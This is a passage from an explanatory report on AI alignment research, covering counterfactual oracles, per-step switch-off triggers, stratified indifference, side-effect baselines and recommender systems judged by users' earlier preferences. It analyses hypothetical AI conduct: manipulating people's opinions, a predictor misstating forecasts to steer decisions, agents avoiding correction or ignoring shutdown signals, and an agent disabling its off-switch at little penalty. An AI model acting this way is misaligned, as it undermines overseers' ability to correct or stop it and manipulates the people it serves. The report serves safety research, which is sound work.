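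*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the absence of such selection a formal requirement. Developers may not train a predictor by rewarding its effects on the world, or even choose between saved versions of it by comparing their errors after deployment. This partly justifies Armstrong's assumption, but the rule is demanding, because companies normally look at how a product has performed in use. The requirement also leaves open whether the predictor could become dangerous partway through training, before it reaches the accuracy on which the main safety argument relies.

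### Other AIs that stay active

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't stop other AIs from influencing the people who consult them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If Alice would respond to the erasure of the first oracle's answer (E₁) by asking the second oracle, the first will predict this, and its best answer, E(F | E₁), will include the effect of the second oracle's answer on her. She wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), where E₂ is the erasure of the second oracle's answer, so that neither answer influences the outcome.

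A reader suggested that the oracle assume all its future answers would go unread too, so that Alice could ask again. Armstrong objected that n erasures in a row have a probability of only εⁿ, and that Alice would probably become very frustrated, and her behaviour in that state would then determine all the oracle's answers. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on asking again.

The problem remains even when the erasure is only imagined. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that plans as if people always saw a blank screen, so the designers never have to erase a real answer. But if the people in this imagined world routinely turn to a second oracle, the answers again become hard to interpret and use.

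Alice can obey a ban, but rival firms may not know they are asking the same question. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profit of the company that would have earned 6. Each publishes its forecasts, and the public responds to the average of the forecasts it sees, by the same rule as in the experiment. The firms use separate random devices to erase forecasts. Each oracle learns only from cases where its own forecast is erased, and in nearly all of those cases people can still read the other firm's forecast.

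If the second firm's oracle says 6, the company earns 7.8 in the first oracle's training data, so the first oracle learns to say 7.8. The second oracle then learns from a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. Each answer keeps raising the other, and if erasures are very rare, both settle close to 10.5. This is the same self-fulfilling forecast an ordinary predictor would have reached, even though each oracle accurately predicts what happens when its own answer goes unread. If both firms used the same random draw, every erasure would erase both answers, the company would earn 6, and both oracles would learn to say 6. But competitors, and anyone else whose forecasts people read, would have to agree to share the draw.

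Christiano described a similar problem with checking for manipulation by asking whether a person's preferences would have been different if an AI had acted differently, such as by showing another advert. If two AIs are trying to manipulate the person in the same direction and one fails, the other still succeeds. The person ends up with the same preferences either way, so neither AI appears to have made a difference.

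Suppose two AIs each run the campaign from the earlier persuasion example, and either campaign alone is enough to raise the probability of goal A from 0.3 to 0.9. Removing one AI leaves the probability at 0.9. It falls back to 0.3 only if both are removed.

Christiano suggested varying all the AIs' decisions at once. He didn't know whether this was realistic, but he thought it wasn't much harder than varying one decision, which is already difficult. He also thought it was not very exotic for many manipulators to push someone in the same direction. For oracles, his suggestion amounts to using one random draw to erase all their answers. If each oracle instead has an independent 1% chance of erasure, two oracles are erased together once in 10,000 times, and ten are erased together once in 10²⁰. A shared draw keeps the chance at 1%, but people may notice that every service has stopped answering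 at once and behave differently. They also still remember everything the AIs told them beforehand.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a predictor what would happen if a random number generator had told people to ignore its output. The paper argues that this is probably not enough, because the predictor can still have indirect effects through other AI systems, and suggests predicting a world with no powerful AIs instead. This would exclude much more of the AIs' influence, but as AI spreads, that world becomes less and less like the one the questioners live in.

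The other AIs may also be hostile. Armstrong ran a contest for good questions to ask oracles, and one contributor proposed asking the oracle to predict a message that the asker would commit to writing to their past self a week later if the oracle stayed silent. People could relay such messages from further and further ahead. But if a world where the oracle stayed silent eventually produced a hostile AI, that AI could write the message, and the oracle would deliver it to the present. Wei Dai's list of unsolved problems includes a related case in which the oracle foresees a hostile agent taking control of its training signal. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating anyone in these cases, but its readers still receive an answer that another agent designed to manipulate them.

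### Answers that stay accurate once people read them

Taylor responded to Armstrong's scrubber by suggesting a sequence of oracles, to deal with people who don't behave sensibly when they receive no prediction. Oracle 0 outputs nothing. Oracle 1 predicts what would happen if oracle 0 took its place, oracle 2 what would happen if oracle 1 did, and so on. For the company that would have earned 6, these are the results:

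| Oracle | Forecast | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 |

The gap between forecast and profit shrinks from 1.8 to about 0.65. The two rival oracles passed through the same forecasts on their way to 10.5, but Taylor's sequence stops after a few steps. If it went on forever, it might settle on a self-fulfilling answer, and subtle feedback would determine which one. Taylor therefore proposed picking the oracle's number at random from 0 to 3, with 3 the most likely, so that each oracle could still condition on an event that sometimes happens.

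The company has only one self-fulfilling forecast, but many questions have several. If a bank survives when people expect it to survive and fails when they expect it to fail, both forecasts are accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even an AI that only makes predictions could then choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) looks for a way to treat all self-fulfilling values even-handedly, so that the predictor can't favour the one that suits it. In Bengio's design, a separate part of the system chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit.

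Some questions have no answer that stays accurate once it is public. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of Covid cases. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the probability of many cases above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. The solution is to give two forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it. Both remain accurate after officials read them, because the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing. Specifying the decision replaces the erasure used with the counterfactual oracle, so no answers have to be discarded.

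However, Hudson points out that the predictor can now influence the decision. Suppose someone wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under plan 1 and a 25% chance under plan 2. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the person picks plan 1 and the predictor's average score is −0.69. If it claims that plan 1 has only a 20% chance, the person picks plan 2, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the average score improves to −0.56.

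Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and score each by how much better it predicts than the others. If one of them steers the person towards a more predictable plan, the others' predictions improve equally, so its score does not rise. Hudson proves that this method can elicit honest forecasts about the plan the person chooses. In a toy environment, the method also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

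Hudson's proof covers single decisions, but the same arithmetic seems to help with a series of questions. Suppose two oracles advise the committee on drought, and each cares about its total score for the week relative to the other's. Exaggerating on Monday still loses an oracle 0.01, but a more predictable committee helps both oracles equally on Tuesday, so the one that exaggerated gains no advantage to offset its loss. The incentive to exaggerate disappears even though neither oracle's reward is episodic. It could return if an oracle could make Tuesday's question easier for itself alone, for instance by prompting a reaction that its rival couldn't predict.

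## A chance of switch-off at every step

An early switch-off event leaves the target to people who never learn what the AI discovers, while a late one lets the AI influence people before they decide. A *per-step trigger* seems to avoid both problems by giving the switch-off event a new chance to occur at every step of the AI's activity, much as the scrubber can erase any one of an oracle's answers. People in the latest off-branch know everything the AI did up to a moment ago, so their wishes are up to date. Because the trigger comes before each act, there is always an off-branch that the next act can't affect.

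An AI that runs for ten steps has ten off-branches, one for each moment at which it could have been switched off, and the people in them may want different things. The designers have to decide whose wishes count. They could average over all the off-branches to get one target for the whole run, or give the AI a new target at each step, taken from the most recent off-branch.

### One target, averaged over every switch-off time

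In the earlier persuasion example, goal A earns the AI 10 and goal B earns it 1. A campaign subtracts 0.5 from what the AI earns and raises the chance that people choose A from 0.3 to 0.9. Suppose the AI now acts in ten steps, with a chance h that the trigger fires before each one. The target averages what people would choose in the ten off-branches, weighting each branch by how likely the trigger was to fire at that moment.

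If the AI campaigns at step 1, only the people in the first off-branch escape the campaign. The chance that the trigger first fires before step k is h(1 − h)ᵏ⁻¹, and the chance that it fires at all is 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰. The campaign therefore reaches this share of the target's weight:

1 − h / (1 − (1 − h)¹⁰)

Reaching all of the weight would add 5.4 to the AI's score, so reaching a share of it adds that share of 5.4. An AI that refrains scores 3.7 whatever h is. The scores below are for an AI that stays on throughout:

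| Chance of switch-off per step | Chance that the AI completes all ten steps | Weight that the campaign reaches | Score with the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 85% | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | One in ten billion | 10% | 3.74 |

The campaign is worthwhile for the AI until h, the chance of switch-off at each step, exceeds about 0.91, at which point the AI is hardly ever running. At any switch-off rate a user would tolerate, the averaged target gives almost no protection. For example, an AI that should complete a thousand steps nine times out of ten needs an h of about 0.0001, and a campaign at its first step would then affect 99.9% of the weight in the averaged target.

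The averaging also rewards the AI for campaigning early. When h is 0.1, a campaign at step 5 reaches only 37% of the weight, because half of the off-branches have already split off. A campaign at step 8 reaches 13% and is barely worthwhile, and one at step 9 isn't worthwhile. So the AI does best to persuade people at the start, when they have the least experience with it and are probably worst at noticing what it is doing.

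Designers could drop the natural weights and give more weight to the first off-branch. To make the campaign not worthwhile for the AI in this example, they would have to give that branch about 91% of the total weight. People who had seen the AI at work would then have at most 9% of the say, so the arrangement would be close to a single early switch-off event and have much the same drawbacks. If persuasion were easier, those people's share would have to be even smaller.

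### A new target at every step

Under the second rule, the AI's target at step 20 is whatever people would want if the AI had been switched off just before that step. As with an oracle's erased answers, an action can't change the target for the step at which the AI takes it.

A chance of switch-off at every step blocks one kind of manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* includes an example in which an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at +100. If the AI's score comes from Bob's opinion after the act, a single exposure is worthwhile. With a trigger just before each act, the rating comes from Bob as he was before the exposure, so an AI that only cares about that rating doesn't expose him.

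An act at step 20 does move the targets for step 21 onwards, though, and how this affects the AI's choice depends on how it values the future. If it adds up the ratings from every step, it loses 100 on the first exposure, recovers that on the second, and has a net gain from the third onwards. In the persuasion example, an AI that scored afresh at each of ten steps would gain 5.4 at each of the nine steps after an opening campaign, for a total of 48.6 against a loss of 0.5.

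An AI might instead judge the whole future by its present target. It then has a reason to keep that target, even if a new one would be easier to satisfy. Suppose a committee favours goal A, but there is a 0.2 chance that its members will change their minds next month. If they do, the AI will spend its later steps on something else, which is a loss of 10 by its present measure. Preventing the change is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the AI gains overall if it gives up only 0.5 to prevent it, perhaps by keeping a persuasive critic away from the members. It might not have to influence anyone, because it could commit its resources to goal A now and leave nothing to redirect later.

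Everitt and Hutter analyse agents of this type, which evaluate the future with whatever reward function they currently hold. Such agents can act inconsistently when their reward function changes. One might carry rocks to a goal area for several steps and then clear them away to make room for diamonds. In one of their grid examples, the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks, and crossing the user's square corrects the mistake. An agent that anticipates this change avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If the agent instead plans as if it would keep its present goal forever, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

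That second agent behaves well only if its reward function is *private*, meaning that it doesn't directly affect anything outside the agent. A number stored in a robot might meet this condition, but people's wishes don't, because people act on them. A committee that favours goal A will also fund it and defend it against critics, so an AI pursuing A gains from keeping the members enthusiastic, even if it never considers that its own target might change.

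One way to remove these incentives is to make the AI plan as if its actions could not change people's minds. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a similar test in which a person stands on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The modified agent plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round. It still responds to the person's actual position and can use the short path when the way is clear. An AI that treated the committee's opinions this way would have no incentive to keep the critic away.

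Another remedy is compensation, which Armstrong's early indifference designs used for a single change at a single moment. His *indifference multiple changes multiple agents* presents a version for many changes and several agents that he developed with Henrik Åslund. If the AI gets 10 points whenever the committee's change of mind would lose it 10, it has no reason to spend 0.5 on the critic.

The crudest remedy is an AI that cares only about the current step. The episodic oracle's reward is also limited to the current step, and the same doubts apply about whether training would produce such an AI. If it did, the AI would gain nothing by changing or preserving any later target.

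### Small changes that add up

Even then, the AI can change people without trying to. If each step shifts 1% of the people it has not yet shifted, then after 100 steps it has shifted

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of them. Half have moved by step 69, and 95% by step 300. The target moves with them, because each off-branch contains everyone whom the earlier steps affected.

This would be hard to detect using only the comparisons the design provides. At every step, the actual world differs from the latest off-branch by at most one person in a hundred, a difference no survey would detect. The large change appears only in a comparison with a world where the AI never ran, and a per-step trigger doesn't provide that comparison.

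An AI that ignores the future may even do things to people that a more far-sighted AI would avoid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of clickbait, which raises a user's immediate satisfaction but makes the user disillusioned with later recommendations. An AI that looks one step ahead always chooses the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not, because the lost trust would count against it. The short-sighted AI gains from the click and not from the disillusionment, so the disillusionment is side-effect influence in the terms used here, though that makes the user no better off.

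A target that moves with people still has some merit, because many of the changes an AI causes in people are reactions to how it has behaved. If it did something alarming last week and people now want it to stop, the latest off-branch contains people who remember last week and want the same thing. A default policy that applies from the first step can leave their alarm out of the target, and some of the shutdown designs discount it. With a per-step trigger, the alarm counts after a delay of one step. But the effects of any persuasion last week enter the target in the same way, and the trigger doesn't separate them from the alarm.

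### Asking what people would have chosen if the AI had held back

Armstrong developed a rule that can work one action at a time in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (2017). His AI doesn't yet know whether people will give it the utility function u or v, and it could influence their choice. He sorts the possible worlds into two groups, or strata, according to what people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action, ∅, such as doing nothing. In the worlds where they would have chosen u, he scores the AI's real action by u, even if that action makes people choose v, and the other worlds work the same way:

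Eₛ(a) = P(u | ∅) × E∅,ᵤ(u | a) + P(v | ∅) × E∅,ᵥ(v | a)

P(u | ∅) is the probability that people choose u after the default action. E∅,ᵤ(u | a) is how well the real action a scores on u in those worlds. The second half does the same for v.

The sorting prevents the lottery trick that was a problem for some of his earlier schemes. Suppose people are equally likely to choose u or v, and the AI holds a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the ticket loses, u is 0 and v is 0.5. If it wins, the AI can use the money to raise its assigned goal to 1. Left alone, the AI expects 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, an average of 0.325.

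The AI's trick is to make people choose u exactly when the ticket wins. One of the simpler compensation schemes that Armstrong considers would assign this a value of 0.75. Under the stratified rule, the AI still gets 0.1 in the worlds where people would have chosen u. In the worlds where they would have chosen v, the AI now works for u when the ticket wins, so v stays at 0.5. The average falls to 0.3, so the AI does better to leave people's choice alone.

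Like other agents that take their goal from a default policy, this one disregards a change of mind that it caused. In a comment under the post, Taylor described what this means for shutdown. Impatient people would switch off an AI that did nothing, while patient people would leave it running. The AI tries to work out which kind it is dealing with and shuts down only for the impatient kind. So it may ignore a shutdown signal from patient people who have seen it do something they dislike. Armstrong confirmed that she had understood the design.

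The result is less severe if the AI applies the rule afresh at every step, with the default "do nothing from now on". Patient people whom the AI alarmed yesterday would press the button today even if the AI now did nothing, so their wish counts. But the earlier difficulty with later targets then returns. Armstrong notes that his agent is not "reflectively stable", meaning it would not choose to leave its own future decisions as they are. The agent is indifferent to how likely people are to choose u as long as it can control what its future copy does, and it has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism by which people make the choice. He adds that compensation could make the agent stable.

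The default can be something other than idleness, as with the wristband robot. In *Stratified learning and action*, Armstrong suggests imagining that the AI obsessively learns what people value. The real AI would then pursue the values that this pure learner would have arrived at, without the usual tension between learning what people want and giving it to them. In the off-branch, the imagined AI keeps asking people questions, so the target would stay more current than if the AI were silent. But a long series of interviews about a person's values may well change those values.

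### Side effects measured from the start or from the latest step

Nobody seems to have tested a per-step target on people, but researchers have tested a closely related idea on simple simulated agents. They were concerned about an AI needlessly damaging other things while doing its task. Like Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI, theirs is penalized for changing the world, and the change is measured against a *baseline*, an unchanged world. Choosing a baseline raises the same question of where the two histories should diverge.

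Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this one.

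The inaction baseline branches like an AI that never started, and the stepwise baseline branches like a per-step trigger. At each step the agent earns its ordinary reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose is *relative reachability*. Write R(x; s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. If the actual state is x and the baseline state is b, the penalty is

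d = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state where that vase is intact, and the measure penalizes it for losing each of those states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore brings a larger penalty than breaking one. A cruder measure that only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline would penalize both equally.

The tests took place in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, and it should leave the sushi alone. In another, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. It should then leave the vase where it is. In the third, a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner for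 good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. These are the results for relative reachability when it takes into account how long each state takes to reach:

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt so that no one eats it, because eating it would make the world irreversibly different from its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. An agent with no penalty did better because it left the sushi alone most of the time.

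With the inaction baseline, the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. This behavior is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline avoids it by penalizing the rescue only once, in the step where the agent earns the reward. It also doesn't penalize the agent when the person eats the sushi, because the person would eat it whatever the agent did at the latest step.

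These experiments show clearly which incentives each baseline creates, but they make the method look more practical than it is. The program used a perfect model of each grid to predict what would happen if it did nothing. The researchers also tuned β separately for each penalty in each grid, choosing the value that gave the best true performance, which is possible only when the dangers of a task are already known. The inaction baseline also passed all three tests, as the stepwise baseline did, when it was paired with a version of relative reachability that ignores travel time. Under that version, rescuing the vase is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and leaves nothing to offset.

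### Effects that arrive late

Because the stepwise baseline resets at every step, it can miss effects that take longer than one step. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna describes an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, doing nothing would also end in a broken vase, so the agent is not penalized for breaking it.

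The same gap can let an agent disable its own off-switch with only a small penalty. Turner and colleagues measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In one of their examples, the only other goal is staying on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With the discount rate from their experiments (each step's reward counts 0.996 times as much as the one before), disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1, even though leaving the switch alone would have led to shutdown and a value of 0. The simplest version of their agent failed a test of this kind.

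The usual solution is a *rollout*. The program simulates two futures of equal length and compares them. In the first, the agent takes the action and then does nothing for many steps. In the second, it does nothing from the start. The dropped vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

Krakovna uses the example of a car to show that rollouts still leave a problem. The agent has to drive along a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving unless the agent acts. There is a red light and a pedestrian ahead. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, and braking later doesn't remove it. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking departs from the baseline and probably incurs one. The inaction baseline instead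 compares every outcome with a parked car, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

So people sometimes want an agent to undo its own effects. Krakovna prefers to return to the inaction baseline and rely on the task's reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent earns reward for every moment that the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it, the agent no longer benefits from putting it back on the belt. Where that isn't feasible, she suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, which combines the inaction and stepwise baselines. Armstrong commented that her example shows that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, as is the agent that wants to bind its later self to its present target.

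*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* raises a further objection. The stepwise baseline is recalculated from the agent's current situation at each step, so the penalty may miss later actions by other systems that the agent started. A baseline in which the agent never acted stays the same whatever the agent does, so it is much harder to get around.

Many researchers still prefer the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalize an action more than once and never penalizes the agent for doing nothing. Both are reasonable aims for a robot that has to avoid breaking the vases around it.

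### From vases to values

Some of these findings seem to apply to changes in what people want. The starting-state baseline corresponds to an AI that serves the wishes people had when it first met them. Such an AI interferes by blocking changes of mind that it had no part in. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he loses interest. The paper calls this *lock-in*.

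Serving people's original wishes doesn't even guarantee that the AI won't change them. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would come to hate the life if he took it up. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to write and keeps doing so after he becomes miserable.

Offsetting also arises if designers penalise an AI for leaving people's opinions different from what they would have been without it. Such an AI would have a reason to make people forget a warning it had given them about a harmful food additive. This doesn't happen when the off-branch is used only to set the AI's target, because the AI then gains nothing by making real people resemble the people in that branch.

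One rule avoids offsetting but is very restrictive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers an AI that may satisfy people's current wishes only if those wishes still develop as they would have without it. In most of the paper's examples, such an AI has to do nothing. The paper also considers a looser rule, which allows influence when every version of the person, before and after the influence, prefers the result to having no AI. This sometimes allows useful help, but not in Bob's case, because the two versions of him disagree about everything the AI could do.

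The stepwise baseline's good results carry over least to a per-step target. In the grid worlds, an agent is penalized for each change at the step where it makes the change, which then becomes part of the baseline. With a per-step target, each change also becomes part of the baseline, but the agent is never penalized for it. If the AI shifts 1% of the remaining people at each step, as in the earlier example, a stepwise penalty on shifting people would add up over 100 steps to the penalty for shifting 63% of them. An AI with only a stepwise target would receive no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the side-effects literature uses its baselines to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge how well an agent performs. A per-step target uses the baseline to judge performance, which the tests never examined.

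Designers could combine the two, with a new target at every step and a penalty for each shift in opinion. That would discourage the slow drift but also introduce the problem of the red light. For example, the AI might tell the committee a misleading story on Monday that will have convinced everyone by Friday. A penalty with rollouts penalizes the AI on Monday. It could retract the story on Wednesday, but the members are by then on course to believe it, so the retraction counts as a new influence and adds a further penalty. This makes the AI less likely to correct itself, and if it doesn't, Friday's target comes from people who believe the story.

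The baselines also rest on different assumptions about the world. According to Turner and colleagues, the starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged things to suit themselves when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that they had set suitable processes going, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep readjusting to what the agent does. The last assumption is reasonable for a factory, where workers can walk around a crate that the robot has moved. For opinions, it means assuming that people can recover from the AI's influence by themselves. They may recover from an ordinary bad argument, which critics will answer within a few weeks, but this is doubtful when the AI has also changed whom they trust.

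Doing nothing is a poor default once people depend on the AI. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a stepwise penalty doesn't penalize the agent for spilling it. A per-step target has a similar problem when the AI runs a hospital's schedules. In every off-branch the schedules have just failed, and people most want the AI back. A better default would be to hand control safely to people. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal by Kosoy in which the agent can delegate to a human at every step, and the baseline is an agent that always does so. People in that off-branch would be running the hospital themselves, although after years of relying on the AI they might not be able to do it well.

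Measuring changes in people is also much harder than measuring changes in a grid. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the program to observe the state of the world. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) compare overseers' scores instead of states. Several weaker overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action an AI agent proposes and a cautious alternative, such as deferring. The penalty grows with the gap between the scores. A controller raises the weight of the penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one, to keep harm close to a rate the user has chosen. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the chosen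 ones.

That method wasn't designed to protect people's values, and drifting values could undermine it if people's own judgements determined which outcomes count as harmful. If a system has settled at the permitted rate of 5% harmful actions, and years of contact with the AI lead people to stop minding three in five of them, people will report harm only 2% of the time. The controller will then relax the penalty until reports return to 5%, and 12.5% of the AI's actions will be harmful by the standards people started with.

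## Recommenders judged by what users wanted before contact

Recommender systems, the programs that choose posts, videos or products for each user, are a good test of whether removing an AI's incentive to influence people also removes the influence. They serve very many people, whose clicks reveal their tastes, and researchers have tried scoring the systems by what users wanted before the first contact. For any one user, the branch point can't come earlier than that. Designers usually record the user's opinions at the start, or predict how those opinions would have developed without the system, instead of using a chance event.

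### The opponent with the mace

A mobile game can sell more items by choosing its players' opponents. It matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the loss on lacking the weapon, and buys it. A patent application describes a scheme like this.

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman used this example to examine a repair that Ryan Carey, Tom Everitt and others had suggested as part of a theory of AI incentives. An ordinary game scores each possible match by what the player will probably buy afterwards, while the repaired game scores it by what the player would buy if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

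Suppose the player knows that a plain sword and a flashy, expensive sword work equally well. Losing to an opponent with the flashy sword would make the player overrate it. But the repaired game predicts purchases from the player's original ranking. Under that ranking, the player buys the plain sword regardless of the opponent, so the game gains nothing by choosing an opponent with the flashy one.

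Suppose the opponent uses a flashy mace instead of a flashy sword. Players learn to use a weapon by watching a strong opponent fight with it, so this match changes both how highly the player ranks the mace and how well the player can handle it. The game has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but still ranking it as before, and its data contain no such player. Two rules fit the data equally well: players buy the weapon they rank highest, or they buy the weapon they know how to use. If the game has learned the second rule, restoring the original ranking changes none of its predictions, and it keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

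More data may not help, because the few players who learn the mace without overrating it are probably unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The game might then choose everyone's opponents based on this artist's behavior.

Armstrong's original design avoids the problem because a random future event is independent of everything the AI does beforehand, so the AI never has to separate two things that always change together. A platform could get some of this advantage by withholding recommendations from a few randomly chosen new users and learning from them what people want without its help.

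Carey, Everitt and their colleagues agreed that an agent with no incentive to control something may still change it while pursuing its real objective. They renamed their concept the *instrumental control incentive* to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous. When opinions are closely tied to something the system still counts, such as the player's skill, the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating those opinions on purpose.

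### Changing people without gaining from it

Holtman, who designed the oracle that plans around a blank screen, gave an example where the repair works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks a post about cats half the time and a post about pandas 40% of the time. But one panda post is enough to make the user a panda enthusiast, who clicks every later panda post. These are the expected numbers of clicks:

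| Five posts about | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from the user's original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. The repaired system goes by the last column and shows cats.

The repair fails if the numbers change slightly. If the user has a 55% chance of clicking a first panda post, the prediction from the user's original opinions is 1.16 clicks for pandas. The repaired system then shows pandas, and the user becomes an enthusiast just as before. The system gets no credit for changing the user, but it changes the user exactly as a manipulative system would have.

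The incentive theory explains this with a diagram in which arrows run from the system's decision to whatever it affects, and from there to the system's score. The system can have an instrumental control incentive on opinions only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the opinions to the score. The repair cuts the chain between the opinions and the score but leaves the arrow from the decision to the opinions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's tendency to influence something whether or not the agent benefits. With the 55% figure, the repaired system has an impact incentive on the user's opinions but no instrumental control incentive.

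Some apparent disagreements in this field come from different definitions of "incentive". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how people's wishes develop, compared with doing nothing. The repaired panda site still has an incentive by that definition, but under the narrower one used in this report, its influence is only a side effect.

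The diagram test also can't distinguish honest influence from manipulation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an AI whose human overseer decides whether to override it. The AI can make an override less likely by behaving well or by tampering with what the overseer sees. Both routes pass through the overseer's observations, so the test flags both. The paper suggests removing the honest route from the diagram. If the AI would still gain by controlling the observations, it has an incentive to manipulate.

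### Rewarding only what bypasses the user's opinions

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, bases a training method on this attention to separate routes. The method is meant for what the paper calls *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are one example. A share price is another, because the law may forbid deliberately influencing it.

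The method scores each action like this:

1. Choose a default action, and predict how the user's opinions would develop after it.
2. Predict what else the action under consideration would affect, while holding the opinions to the course from step 1.
3. Reward the action according to that mixed prediction.

The system is rewarded for an action's effects on everything except opinions. Default-policy designs, such as the one for the child choosing a career, are special cases of this method.

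In the earlier example of the person on the riverside path, the long way round earns the agent 1 and the short path earns 10. An agent trained by this method takes the long way. If it takes a random action one time in ten, it occasionally knocks the person in by accident and then uses the short path, which raises its average from 1 to 1.43. A developer who chose between agents by their ordinary scores would therefore prefer the one that takes random actions.

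For effects that last more than one step, no experiment can measure the quantity the method rewards. Opinions and everything else keep affecting each other, so nobody observes a world where only one of them responded to the action. This is a more general form of the mace problem. Designers have to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

Farquhar and his co-authors used a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learned to predict which articles users would click. Users who clicked became more loyal to the site, and all users became slightly more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, the networks with the best scores replaced the worst, so a network could benefit from making its users more predictable. The repaired versions calculated those scores as if users' interests had followed a default course. One version kept interests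 as they were at the start, another assumed a small natural drift, and a third simulated a site that picked articles at random.

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. The version with the simulated random site did slightly better than the other two.

But interests still drifted, and much of the remaining influence in this simulation came from accurate recommendations. Even a site that chose everything at random caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate site caused more because it showed them the same topics more often. Another method, which moved the networks to a different group of users at every step, slowed the drift at first by slowing the learning, but the drift increased when the networks eventually became more accurate.

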